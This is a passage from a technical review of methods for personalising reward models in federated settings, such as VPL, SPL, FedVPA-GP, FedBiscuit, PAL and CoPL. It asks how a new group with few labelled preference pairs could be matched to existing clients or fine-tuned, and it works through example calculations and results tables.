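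They checked for collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably from user to user. The table gives the share of active units for the smaller model. SPL (Swap-guided Preference Learning) is their own method.

| β | VPL, two user types | VPL, four user types | SPL, two user types | SPL, four user types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% | 73% | 77% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 0% | 93% | 82% |
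| 0.00003 | 14% | 0% | 70% | 77% |

With two user types, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest β, where the penalty is weakest. If the penalty alone caused collapse, VPL should have been least likely to collapse there. This result fits Kim and Kim's suspicion that a reward model can learn not to use z for other reasons.

An active z isn't necessarily useful. With 88% of its units active, VPL was right in 62.4% of cases, while a shared reward model with no z reached 62.3%. An experimenter who only checks that z varies between clients could miss this failure.

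When Kim and Kim gave the smaller model only two to four choices per user instead of up to eight, VPL's active units rose from 0% to 31% on the four-type data, but its accuracy of 56.9% was still no better than a shared model's. The training set as a whole remained large, so this scarcity differs from that of a federated client with few records. Still, the result suggests that fewer choices can make z useless without producing the usual sign of collapse.

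VPL did much worse here than in the original results, where it beat the shared reward model by 25 percentage points with two user types. But the shared reward model scored 62% in Kim and Kim's version of the two-user test and 50% in the original, so the two tests can't have been equally hard. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often VPL fails.

### Reversing a user's choices

Kim and Kim propose testing for a collapsed encoder by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in all of a user's labelled pairs, then running both the original and swapped pairs through the encoder. The swapped pairs describe an imaginary user with the opposite taste. On a toy dataset about pets, a working encoder that returned a mean of μ for the real user returned roughly −μ for the imaginary one, with almost the same variance. A collapsed encoder returned the same distribution for both.

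SPL turns this observation into an extra training loss. If ℓ stands for the logarithm of the variance, the loss is

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors and η weights the second part. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction.

SPL has two other components. The first reshapes the normal distribution of z into a more flexible one, using one signal that reverses when the labels are swapped and another that stays the same. The second uses z to rescale and shift each dimension of the response's embedding before the model computes a reward.

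On the four-type data, SPL reached 61.6% and 62.2% with the two Llama models, compared with about 57% for VPL. With the larger model, the swap loss alone left every unit inactive, the flexible distribution alone activated 11% of them, and the two together activated 94%. SPL's advantage was only about one point with two user types, where VPL's z was mostly active at the same β.

These experiments show that SPL can repair the encoder, but they don't test whether the repaired encoder can recognise the preferences of a user type missing from training. The swap check needs no new data, so a consortium could run it on a new client's choices before relying on the resulting z.

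### A prior made from other clients

Koo and colleagues presented their federated method, FedVPA-GP, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It keeps the encoder and z but changes what constrains z during training. For each pair of responses, the encoder receives the difference between the language model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. It outputs a distribution over a 32-dimensional z, and a cap on the variance makes it harder for this distribution to match a broad prior.

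The first change replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of other clients' distributions. For client i, the prior is

p_i(z) = Σ_j w_j · N(z; μ_j, σ_j²),

where j runs over the clients from the previous round and N is a normal distribution. Clients in the first round use the standard normal prior because no other distributions exist yet.

Suppose a client's distribution has mean 1.8 and variance 0.25. Under a standard normal prior, its penalty before multiplying by β is 1.94. If two other clients have the same variance and means of 2 and −2, using an equal mixture of their distributions as the prior reduces the penalty to 0.77. Giving 90% of the weight to the client with mean 2 reduces it to 0.19. The mixture therefore lets a client keep an unusual z with only a small penalty, provided that another client has a similar one.

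Each client learns its own weights during local training:

w_j = exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ) / Σ_k exp((log π_k + g_k) / τ).

Here π_j is a learnable score for client j, g_j is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on a few clients. The noise makes the client try different mixtures, and the formula stays smooth enough for gradient descent. The scores stay on the client's machine and don't enter the average.

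The second change is an orthogonal loss that pushes clients towards separate points in the space of z. The server clusters the clients' mean vectors and assigns each client to one of M prototypes, which are learnable vectors that stand for types of preference. Each client then adds

‖z − p_y‖² + γ ‖P Pᵀ − I‖²

to its training loss. The first part pulls z towards the assigned prototype p_y. In the second part, P is the matrix of all prototypes and I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is smallest when the prototypes are at right angles and have length 1.

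With the published settings, the prototype pulls on z much more strongly than the prior does. Moving from the standard normal prior to the 90% mixture reduces the prior term by 1.75 in the example, or 0.0175 after multiplication by β. A z at distance 1 from its prototype adds 1 to the loss. Koo and colleagues plot z during training and show that the two types of client separate clearly. The loss rewards that separation, so the plot is weak evidence that z has captured what the clients prefer.

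In the reported ablation, the prototypes and the mixture prior each improved results on their own. The method also tolerated uneven populations. With eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients, it reached win rates of 68.25% for helpfulness and 87.23% for harmlessness, close to its results with five of each. This is surprising because the server uses balanced clustering. If it divides ten clients into two groups of five, at least three of the eight helpfulness clients must share a prototype with a harmlessness client. Either the groups weren't strictly equal or having the correct prototype matters less than the loss suggests.

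### What clients send

At the end of a round, each client sends the server three things:

- its updated copy of the shared parameters, including the encoder;
- the mean and variance of its z, averaged over its training data;
- the number of its labelled pairs.

The server averages the parameters, weighting every client equally, and sends the means and variances to the next round's participants. A client's choices stay local, but the server and other clients receive the mean of its z, which summarizes its preferences. If z works as intended, this mean shows what kind of replies the client likes.

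Koo and colleagues report an overhead of about 0.9 million parameters, or 0.18% of the smaller language model they used. The means and variances take up 256 bytes per client per round, and a round takes 1.18 times as long as in FedDPO, a simpler method that trains one shared language model directly on the clients' choices. The 256 bytes don't include the new parameters, which clients also have to send and which add about 3.6 megabytes at four bytes each. That is still modest compared with the LoRA adapters, which are also megabytes in size and which every compared method exchanges.

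A new client downloads the encoder and computes its latent preference vector z from its own preference pairs. It does not need other clients' distributions or a cluster assignment, because the mixture prior and the prototypes appear only in the training loss. However, if the language model that uses z runs on the server, the client has to send z there.

### Ten clients held out from training

Koo and colleagues tested this with 20 simulated clients. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices between replies, with one part about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Ten clients held only helpfulness choices and ten held only harmlessness choices. Five from each group took part in training. For the other ten clients, the encoder estimated z from their local data without changing any weights.

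The comparison includes FedDPO; FedBiscuit, which trains shared models to pick the better of two replies; and FedVPL, a plain federated version of VPL with a standard normal prior and no orthogonal loss. The table gives win rates in per cent. A judge based on GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of the language model before fine-tuning.

| Method | Helpful, seen clients | Helpful, unseen clients | Harmless, seen clients | Harmless, unseen clients |
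|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 46.35 | 47.27 | 78.62 | 79.15 |
| FedBiscuit | 47.32 | 47.62 | 79.25 | 78.42 |
| FedVPL | 56.23 | 49.25 | 83.82 | 75.21 |
| FedVPA-GP | 65.28 | 63.16 | 94.25 | 91.23 |

On unseen clients, FedVPA-GP lost only 2.1 percentage points in helpfulness and 3.0 in harmlessness, and it stayed 16 and 12 points ahead of FedDPO. FedVPL lost 7.0 and 8.6 points, which left it barely more helpful than FedDPO and less harmless. A badly learned preference vector z can therefore be worse than no personalisation.

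FedVPL did well on the clients it had trained on and badly on the others, which suggests that z fitted the training clients too closely. This doesn't look like complete posterior collapse. If z carried no information, the model would treat seen and unseen clients the same, and their scores should differ as little as FedDPO's do.

The small differences are hard to interpret because the table has no error bars and the appendix sets a maximum of 30 samples per evaluation. A win rate of 65% from 30 comparisons has a standard error of almost nine points. The published percentages aren't multiples of a thirtieth, so they must be averages of several evaluations, but the paper doesn't report how many. The 12- and 16-point advantages over FedDPO are more likely to be real than the difference between losing 2 points and losing none.

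The judge was also told to pick the reply that is "more helpful and harmless" for both columns, so the columns presumably differ in the conversations tested, not in the judging criterion. In the described procedure, the fine-tuned model's reply always came first, so any bias toward the first reply would raise every win rate in the table.

The server used the preference predictor to label pairs of generated replies and trained the language model on them before the judge saw any replies, so the win rates don't measure how often the predictor itself is right about an unseen client. The paper also doesn't state how many labelled pairs each unseen client supplied, a number the Russian institute would need before designing a questionnaire.

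All ten unseen clients had preferences that were already in the training data. There were two such preferences, so Koo and colleagues set the number of prototypes to two. Training pulled every z towards one of these two points, so the model was trained on few values elsewhere. A client that wants brevity or a formal tone has no matching prototype. Koo and colleagues suggest using more prototypes for richer data but leave that to future work.

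### Whether z can change which reply wins

For personalisation to work, two clients with different z must be able to rank the same two replies differently. The printed formula of FedVPA-GP makes this doubtful. It computes scores for the choices "A" and "B" as

scores(A, B | z) = base scores(A, B) + f(z),

where the base scores come from the shared model and f turns z into one adjustment for "A" and one for "B". The network f receives z but not the replies. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore

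g(A, B) + c(z),

where g is the difference between the base scores and c is the difference between the two adjustments. Once z is fixed, c is the same number for every pair. It can make a client favour whichever reply comes first, but it can't make the client favour helpful replies over cautious ones.

Suppose the shared model scores a cautious reply higher than a more helpful one by g = 1, and this difference depends only on content. One client has c = 1.5 and another has c = −1.5. The table shows the model's prediction of how often each client will choose the cautious reply.

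| Client | Cautious reply shown as A | Cautious reply shown as B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1.5 | 92% | 38% | 65% |
| c = −1.5 | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| No adjustment | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The clients have different position preferences, but averaged over both orders, they prefer the cautious reply equally often. For any c, this average is above 50% exactly when g is positive. If the order is random, the personal term only makes the predictions less certain.

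The original VPL doesn't have this problem, because it joins z to the response's embedding and passes them through hidden layers, which can make the effect of z on the reward depend on the response. Without those layers, the reward would be a weighted sum of the embedding and z, so z would add the same amount to both responses' rewards and cancel out of the gap between them. SPL also avoids the problem, because it multiplies dimensions of the embedding by numbers that depend on z.

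The appendix of the FedVPA-GP paper doesn't remove the difficulty. Clients also train LoRA adapters along with the predictor, which can improve the base scores, but they share the adapters, so the improvement is the same for everyone. Another module adds a vector computed from z to the language model's input, where it could interact with the text. The appendix places this module's training in the second stage, in which the language model learns to write replies, and the formula for scoring replies doesn't include the module. But the server's procedure lists it among the parts loaded from the predictor, so the actual program may use z in a way that the formula omits.

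Training may also leak the label. As printed, the procedure computes z from the chosen and rejected replies of the same pair whose label the model must predict. Both replies are in one text, with A before B, so their internal vectors may encode their positions. The difference "chosen minus rejected" could then reveal whether the chosen reply was A or B, and f(z) could use that to predict the label without learning anything about the client's preferences.

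For the smaller language model, Koo and colleagues randomly removed the base scores in half of the training steps to make the model rely on z. In those steps, it has to choose between "A" and "B" from z alone, with no information about the replies themselves. If the replies are in random order, z would help by encoding the position of the chosen reply, but not by encoding that the client likes helpful replies.

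This interpretation is based on the printed formulas and is not a published finding. If z can't change the ranking, something else must explain the 16-point advantage over FedDPO. z may act as a label for the type of conversation. The helpfulness and harmlessness clients hold different pairs, and the split doesn't make any two clients label the same pair in opposite ways. A language model that receives z could learn to write differently for the two types of conversation even if the predictor ranks replies identically for all clients.

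A direct test would take one pair of replies, show it in both orders, and compare the predictor's ranking under a helpfulness client's z with its ranking under a harmlessness client's z. Giving unseen clients the z of the opposite type and measuring the win rates again would show whether the language model depends on it. If the formula is accurate, a small change would repair it. The log-odds could be

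g(A, B) + u(z) · (h_A − h_B),

where h_A and h_B are vectors that represent the replies and u(z) is a vector computed from z. The personal term then changes sign when the replies trade places, and a client's z can favour one kind of content over another.

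## Matching a new group to known clusters, prototypes or similar users

A server can train several predictors, each for clients with similar preferences. A new group can then use the predictor of the cluster it most resembles, mix several prototypes according to its similarity to each, or average over the individual users most similar to it. Each successive option lets the group's predictions differ more from those of any single known group, but all three derive them from other people's preferences.

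### Adopting one cluster's predictor

FedBiscuit, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, trains several selectors. A selector is a language model that reads a prompt with two replies and outputs "A" or "B". Clients train it on every pair in both orders, so it gains nothing from favouring the reply that comes first. The procedure has four steps:

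1. The server trains three or five selectors one after another, for 50 rounds each. All start from the same pretrained model, but the server draws clients at random in each round, so the selectors end up slightly different.
2. The server sends all selectors to all clients. Each client computes every selector's average loss on a small validation set of its own pairs and reports the losses.
3. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If one selector attracts too many clients, the server moves some of them to their next-best selector until the cluster sizes differ by at most one.
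4. Each client trains only its own cluster's selector, and the server merges the copies within each cluster. After 50 or 100 rounds, the assignment starts again.

The lowest-loss rule comes from *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Chung and colleagues, 2020). Their algorithm, IFCA, alternates between estimating each client's cluster and improving each cluster's model. They report that it beat the baselines by 5 to 8% on image benchmarks built to contain clusters.

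The Russian institute could apply the same rule after training. It would download the selectors, compute each one's loss on some Russian choices and keep the one with the lowest loss. The download is small because the selectors share one base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters. Wu and colleagues did not test this. They held out no clients and used the selectors only together, to vote on pairs of generated replies. They then trained a single language model for everyone on the majority's choices. Koo and colleagues report scores for FedBiscuit on unseen clients, but these are win rates for a language model's replies, so they don't show whether a new client would find the right selector.

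A rough calculation shows how many labelled pairs the institute would need. Only pairs on which the selectors disagree help to tell them apart. Suppose two selectors are equally confident, and Russians agree with the better one on 70% of the pairs where the two disagree. The rule then finds the better selector with a probability of 84% after five such pairs and 95% after 15. If the selectors disagree on a third of all pairs, the institute has to collect about 15 labelled pairs to reach 84% and 45 to reach 95%.

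The balancing in step 3 makes the method worse for newcomers with rare preferences. Wu and colleagues' summarisation data came from 53 annotators, so three balanced clusters have 17 or 18 members each. If only eight annotators shared an unusual taste, their cluster would contain at least nine others, who could outweigh them when the server merges the copies. No selector would then fit a newcomer with the same taste. Balancing makes sense when the selectors vote, because a selector that few clients have trained would vote badly. A consortium that wants to place newcomers has less reason to balance the clusters.

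The consortium also has to choose the number of clusters before it knows which preferences exist. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) set IFCA to look for two clusters in synthetic regression data that had five. IFCA's error was much higher than that of a method that doesn't need the number in advance.

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) includes a theorem about how alike the members of a cluster must be. If each client's preferred direction of change is close enough to the cluster's shared direction, one small shared update improves the model for every member, by the paper's measure. A new group could check something similar by computing a gradient on its own choices and comparing it with the cluster's last updates, if the server publishes them.

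There is little evidence so far that FedBiscuit's clusters capture differences in taste. On summaries, a single shared selector did better than three or five clustered ones for two of the three selector models. Wu and colleagues explain that the annotators had met from time to time to reach a consensus, which left little disagreement to capture. For question answering, they divided Reddit data among 200 simulated clients by topic and used the number of likes as the preference label. Each question appeared at only one client, so no two clients labelled the same pair in opposite ways, and the clusters may have followed topics instead of tastes. With Llama-2, the best clustered result was a win rate of 5.63%, against 5.25% for the single selector, each with an error of about 0.3 points.

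### Mixing prototypes

If a client's preferences lie between two clusters, neither cluster's model will fit it fully. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) describes a variant of IFCA that lets different examples on the same device belong to different clusters. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) learn K prototypes, each a typical set of preferences, and describe every user as a weighted mix of them, with K nonnegative weights that add up to one. They built PAL for pooled data, with every user's choices on one machine.

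PAL has two versions. In PAL-A, each prototype is a point in the space of embeddings, and a user's ideal point is the weighted average

a = w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K.

The closer a response lies to the ideal point, after a learned mapping f, the more the user should like it. In PAL-B, each prototype depends on the prompt and gives every response its own reward r_k. The user's reward is

r(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + … + w_K r_K(x).

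PAL fits the mapping and the prototypes to all training users' choices, and fits each user's weights only to that user's choices. For a new user, it freezes the mapping and the prototypes and fits the weights by gradient descent. With two prototypes, this means estimating one number. Before the new user has labelled anything, the average weights of the training users can serve as a first guess.

### Five choices and one weight

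Suppose PAL-B has learned two prototypes. One likes long, serious replies and the other likes short, funny ones. When two replies differ only in length, the first prototype gives the longer reply a reward 2 higher, and the second gives it a reward 2 lower. For a newcomer with weight w on the first prototype, the reward gap is

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2.

The newcomer labels five such pairs and picks the longer reply in four. These choices are most probable when the weight gives the longer reply an 80% chance of being picked. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 80% corresponds to a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so w = (1.39 + 2)/4 = 0.85.

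This estimate is imprecise because a single choice can move the weight by 0.15 to 0.25. With three longer replies chosen out of five, w would be 0.60. With five out of five, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, so w would stop at its maximum of 1, where the model predicts 88%.

The mixture also gains little over the nearest prototype here. The mixture gives an 80% probability that the newcomer will pick the longer reply, and the nearest prototype gives 88%. Their average losses on the five choices are 0.50 and 0.53, respectively. Mixing matters more when the prototypes weight several qualities differently, because the newcomer can then agree with one prototype on some pairs and with the other on the rest.

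Another newcomer likes long, funny replies. She picks the longer reply in three pairs that differ only in length and the funnier reply in two pairs that differ only in humour. In this model, the gap for humour is the negative of the gap for length, because whatever moves the mixture towards long replies also moves it towards serious ones. The best-fitting weight is w = 0.60, which predicts that she picks longer replies 60% of the time and funny ones 40% of the time, so the model favours the wrong reply in every pair that differs only in humour. If she labelled 250 pairs of each kind, the best weight would be 0.5 and the model would predict 50% for both kinds.

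The new user's average loss is 0.67, close to the 0.69 that a model would get by giving each reply a 50% chance. A loss this high could mean that neither existing prototype fits her or that she answers at random. Sorting her choices by kind would show that they aren't random, because she picks the longer reply every time and the funnier reply every time. Matching her preferences requires a third prototype, and somebody has to supply the data for it.

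A mixture also stays within the range of its prototypes on any single question. If every prototype in PAL-B ranks one answer above another, so does every mixture of them. With Americans and Turks as prototypes, every mixture puts democracy ahead of the economy, so no choice of weights predicts a share close to the 83% of Russians who chose the economy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest updating the prototypes as new users arrive, but leave that to future work.

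### What PAL guarantees for unseen users

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse PAL does on new users than the best possible mapping and prototypes would do if each new user's ideal weights were known. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra loss is at most of the order of

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where D is the length of the embeddings, N is the number of training users and m is the number of choices each user labels.

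The term with m measures the error from having only a limited number of the newcomer's own choices. It depends on the number of prototypes, K, and not on D, so a newcomer needs few examples when K is small. Quadrupling the number of choices halves this term. The term with N measures the error in what the model learned from other people, and it shrinks only as more people take part in training. For 512-dimensional embeddings, D² is about 262,000, so the bound is useful only with far more training users than that. It gives no guarantee for a consortium of eight countries, each treated as one user.

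The proof covers PAL-A with a linear mapping f. It assumes that the responses in each pair are independent random draws, spread evenly over all directions in the embedding space, but embeddings of real text are not spread evenly. It also assumes that new users come from the same distribution as the training users, which is doubtful for countries that join late. Even where these assumptions hold, the proof bounds only the average distance from the best mixture across new users. If no mixture suits a new user, PAL can meet the bound and still predict that user's preferences badly.

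### PAL's results with few examples

The main test used Reddit posts, each with two summaries. Chen and colleagues trained on the ten annotators who had labelled the most pairs, at least 1,000 each, and tested on 31 others. The labels followed two rules rather than the annotators' own choices. In the training data, taken from an earlier study, a majority of users always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter one. Chen and colleagues relabelled the 31 new users by the same rules, with 70% preferring the longer summary. Training therefore included both types of user, and a single choice is in principle enough to tell which type a new user is.

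The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent with two prototypes and a small language model, OPT-350M. "Large" versions also train the language model, while "Tiny" versions leave it frozen.

| Model | Training users | New users, 10 choices | New users, 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| PAL-A-Large | 90.0 | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 79.5 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| PAL-A-Tiny | 52.9 | 50.1 | 50.4 |

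PAL-B-Large adapts almost perfectly. The 36% accuracy gain for unseen users claimed in PAL's abstract is a lead of 36 percentage points over P-DPO, an earlier personalised method that scored about 55%. But P-DPO gives every unseen user the same general profile, so the comparison shows the benefit of adapting to new users but not how PAL compares with other ways of adapting.

About 70% of new users want long summaries, so a rule that always picks the longer summary would be right about that often. PAL-A-Large is only slightly more accurate than this rule, even with 100 choices per user and only one number to fit. It reached 90% on the training users with the same two prototypes, so the failure is in placing new users. The guarantee for unseen users covers a linear version of PAL-A, the variant that did worse in this test.

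In simulations where users were mixtures of several prototypes, new users needed about 40 choices to reach the accuracy of training users. This figure is a better guide for the institute than the ten choices in the Reddit test, although the simulated responses were random vectors rather than text.

Chen and colleagues also examined Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of choices between generated images, and found only 701 disagreements among 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had labelled. They used one prototype for this dataset, which switches personalisation off. They attribute the low number of disagreements to the strict instructions that annotators receive, and they call for data that record people's own tastes.

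### Finding similar users in a graph

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares the newcomer with individual training users rather than with a few prototypes that summarise them, as a shop does when it recommends what similar customers bought. This approach, called collaborative filtering, works even when each person has judged very few items. Like PAL, CoPL needs everyone's choices in one place.

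CoPL first builds a graph whose nodes are users and responses. When a user prefers one response to another, the graph gets a positive link from the user to the chosen response and a negative link to the rejected one. Over four rounds, a neural network updates each user's embedding from the responses the user judged, and each response's embedding from the users who judged it. Two users who never labelled the same pair can end up with similar embeddings if a chain of other users and responses connects them. The inner product of a user's embedding and a response's embedding is the user's score for that response, and training adjusts the network so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones.

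These scores exist only for responses in the graph. To score new text, CoPL trains a language model as the reward model, with one LoRA adapter shared by all users and eight others, called experts. In each adapted layer, the user's embedding determines which single expert to add and how strongly.

To place a newcomer, CoPL looks up training users who also preferred one of the responses that the newcomer chose. It scores how well each such user u would have predicted the newcomer's choices,

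γ_u = Σ log sigmoid(s(u, chosen) − s(u, rejected)),

and gives u a weight proportional to exp(γ_u / 0.07). The newcomer's embedding is the weighted average of these users' embeddings. No gradient training takes place.

The small divisor makes the average very selective. If one user's scores give each of the newcomer's eight choices a probability of 80% and another's give each 75%, their γ values are −1.79 and −2.30, and the first user gets about 1,600 times as much weight. CoPL therefore relies on a few close matches. An average of known embeddings also lies between them, so a newcomer unlike all known users has the same problem as with PAL.

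Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on a version of the UltraFeedback data from the VPL experiments. They simulated 10,000 training users in two or four equal groups, each of which judged responses by one quality. In the runs below, every user labelled 8 pairs in the two-group version and 16 in the four-group version, out of a pool of 25,993. The 100 new users came from the same groups and labelled the same number of pairs. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 50 test pairs per new user for reward models based on Gemma with two and seven billion parameters.

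| Method | Two groups, 2B | Two groups, 7B | Four groups, 2B | Four groups, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 62.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| VPL | 60.8 | 62.7 | 54.0 | 58.5 |
| PAL-A | 59.8 | 63.1 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| CoPL | 63.9 | 64.1 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Separate model for each true group | 64.7 | 67.4 | 61.3 | 62.0 |

With four groups, CoPL is about six points better than the shared model and matches models that were told each user's group. With two groups, it leads by one or two points, and the standard error from sampling 5,000 test pairs alone is about 0.7 points. The shared model scores well with two groups because the groups agree on many test pairs. On the pairs where they disagree, the shared model was right 49.9% of the time for training users, and VPL was right 50.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues report that CoPL was nearly as accurate on these pairs as the models that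 were told each user's group.

The comparison understates PAL's performance because Choi and colleagues used PAL-A, which adapted poorly to new users in Chen and colleagues' own test. Choi and colleagues also gave PAL-A ten prototypes, although the data had only two or four types of user.

On the four-group data with the smaller model, CoPL's weighted average of a new user's neighbours scored 61.6%, compared with 59.9% for an unweighted average and 59.2% for fitting a new embedding by gradient descent. Gradient descent probably overfitted, because it had to fit 512 numbers to 16 choices. Eight choices were enough for most of the benefit.

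The graph is much more accurate than the reward model. For responses it contains, its scores ranked the preferred response higher in 85 to 90% of unseen pairs for training users. CoPL is evidently good at identifying similar users, and most of the errors arise when the language model has to recognise the preferred quality in new text. Choi and colleagues suspect that models of this size miss subtle differences between responses.

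A newcomer can't use its existing records, because CoPL needs choices between responses that are already in the graph. When 10,000 people each label 8 of 25,993 pairs, about three people label each pair. Eight choices therefore connect a newcomer to about 25 people who judged the same pairs. A consortium with fewer participants would need a smaller pool of pairs or more labels from each person for the same overlap.

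### What federated versions would need

With PAL, the server could average the shared mapping and prototypes after each round while each client kept its own weights private. The Russian institute would then download the trained model, fit its weights locally and send nothing back.

The training clients would have less privacy than this division suggests. In PAL-A, the gradient for prototype k is the user's weight w_k times a vector that is the same for all prototypes. After one plain gradient step, a client with weights 0.85 and 0.15 has moved one prototype 5.7 times as far as the other, and the server can calculate the weights from that ratio. Secure aggregation, which Wu and colleagues recommend for their selectors, would prevent this by letting the server see only many clients' combined update. Another risk is that a client with only one kind of preference will fit its data by shifting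 the shared mapping, as in federated VPL, instead of learning which prototype it resembles.

CoPL is harder to divide between server and clients because every link in its graph records a preference, so storing the graph on the server would reveal who chose what. The clients could hold their own links, but they would then have to exchange data each time the embeddings are updated. A newcomer that sends its choices to the server to be placed in the graph reveals them too. It could instead download the 10,000 user embeddings, about 20 megabytes, but it could then multiply any of them with a response's embedding and predict that user's choice with the graph's accuracy of 85 to 90%. The server could publish only averages over many users, but these would be prototypes, and CoPL could no longer compare the newcomer with individual users.

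Recent federated systems contain several of the necessary parts:

- In *SPIRE* (2025), which trains image-generating diffusion models, a new client downloads the shared model and trains only a small private embedding. The paper's theory links this embedding to private mixing weights over shared components, much like PAL's.
- *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) averages the encoders of similar clients into prototypes, and each client uses its own weighted mixture of them.
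- *Learning Evolving Preferences* (2026), a federated recommender system, keeps a collection of prototypes on the server and returns the most similar ones to each client. The part of the model that makes the final prediction stays private.
- *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) leaves each client's reward model on the client's own machine and trains a shared router for models that handle images and text. The router sends each input to the reward model best able to judge it, so it matches inputs to clients, not newcomers to groups.

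For language-model preferences, Koo and colleagues' FedVPA-GP comes closest to matching a new group with known ones. Its clients learn weights over one another's distributions, but it uses those weights only during training. There appears to be no federated version of PAL or CoPL for language-model preferences yet. PAL would be easier to try, and a first test could hold out a whole type of preference, such as one for long and funny responses, instead of holding out more users who share the training users' preferences.

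## Fine-tuning the shared model on the new group's own data

With clusters or prototypes, a new group can only get some version of the preferences that training clients already had. But local fine-tuning changes the predictor's weights, so with enough labelled pairs the Russian institute could in principle fit any preference. With few pairs and few training steps, the result depends heavily on the starting weights, so most research on this approach is about how a consortium should prepare the shared model.

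### Judging a starting point by what follows

Meta-learning judges a starting point by its accuracy after a few training steps, not before. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from 2017, builds this criterion into the training objective. Let L_c(θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on client c's data, and let α be the step size. Ordinary training minimises the average of L_c(θ) over clients. MAML with one step minimises the average of

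L_c(θ − α ∇L_c(θ)),

which is each client's loss after one gradient step of its own.

Suppose θ is a single number and two clients have the losses (θ − 2)² and 4(θ + 1)². Ordinary training ends at θ = −0.4, where the losses add up to 7.2. If each client then takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the total falls to 3.7. Starting from θ = 1.4 gives a total of 23.4, but one step brings it down to 1.2. The client with the steeper loss can correct a large error in a single step, so the best starting point is closer to the minimum of the slower client.

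Per-FedAvg (2020) applies this objective to federated clients. *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for language models trained on preference pairs. With the same training loss, Per-FedAvg was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than plain federated averaging on clients that had all taken part in training.

Plain federated averaging can have a similar effect, and the most striking example for preferences comes from Kim and colleagues.

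### A shared model at chance

In their simulation with opposing preferences about language level and humour, Kim and colleagues first gave each of the four groups ten clients. They trained three kinds of starting model with the same number of updates, equivalent to 200 communication rounds. Each client then fine-tuned its starting model on its own pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on each client's test pairs.

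| Starting point | Before fine-tuning | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 50.45 | 52.15 |
| A separate model for each true group | 92.20 | 91.45 |
| One model trained by federated averaging | 50.40 | 93.45 |

The federated model overtook the separate models, which fit the right preferences from the beginning, and every group passed 90% within ten steps. The federated model was trained on data from all 40 clients, whereas each separate model was trained on data from only ten. The separate models are a reference point that a real server couldn't build, because it doesn't know the true groups.

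Before fine-tuning, the federated model was least accurate, at about 20%, for clients who wanted elementary, serious replies. Ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to reverse most of the model's decisions for these clients, as was needed.

Kim and colleagues explain this with their distinction between detecting a difference and deciding which side of it is better. When the server averages the clients' models, the result keeps their shared ability to detect the difference, but their opposing decisions about which side is better cancel out.

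A two-parameter model shows how this can happen. Let the reward gap between a humorous and a serious reply be s · d, where d is how strongly the model detects humour and s determines which reply it favours. At the start, d = 1 and s = 0, so the model gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. One client always picks the humorous reply, another always picks the serious one, and both use a step size of 1.

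After one local step, s is 0.5 for the client that likes humour and −0.5 for the other. This step leaves d unchanged because its gradient is proportional to s, which was zero. After another step, s is 0.88 and −0.88, and d has risen to 1.19 for both clients because stronger detection now lowers the loss for each of them. The server averages the two copies and gets s = 0 and d = 1.19. The model still predicts 50%, but the next client that fine-tunes it will move s faster, because the gradient of s is proportional to d.

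If the clients took only one local step per round, d would never grow. It would also never grow if a central server trained on both clients' pairs together, because their gradients would cancel at every step. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that the federated model's advantage after adaptation grew as they increased the number of local steps per round from 1 to 30. The advantage largely disappeared when they made the learning rate ten times smaller. The clients' models apparently have to move some distance apart before averaging them is useful.

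The model in the example would stay undecided, but the real pooled model was extremely confident and was right half the time. On test pairs it got right, the chosen reply's reward was on average 16 higher than the rejected one's, and on pairs it got wrong, it was 15.8 lower. Memorisation may be part of the reason. The dataset has 26,000 pairs for each style dimension, exactly enough for 40 clients with 650 pairs each, so each pair probably belonged to only one client. A pooled model could then fit the training labels pair by pair without resolving the conflict between groups.

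### Gradient Quotient and Headroom

Kim and colleagues use two measures to judge how well a starting point will adapt. The Gradient Quotient, which they took from earlier work on initialising neural networks, measures how much a client's gradient changes after one step. For client c and layer l, it is

GQ(c, l) = (1/n) Σ_i | g_i(θ − η g(θ)) / g_i(θ) − 1 |,

where g is the gradient of the client's loss, η is the step size, and i runs over the n trainable parameters of the layer. If a component of the gradient is 0.50 before the step and 0.45 after it, it contributes 0.1. If it changes sign and becomes −0.05, it contributes 1.1. When the quotient is low, successive steps point in nearly the same direction and add up. When it is high, later steps can undo earlier ones.

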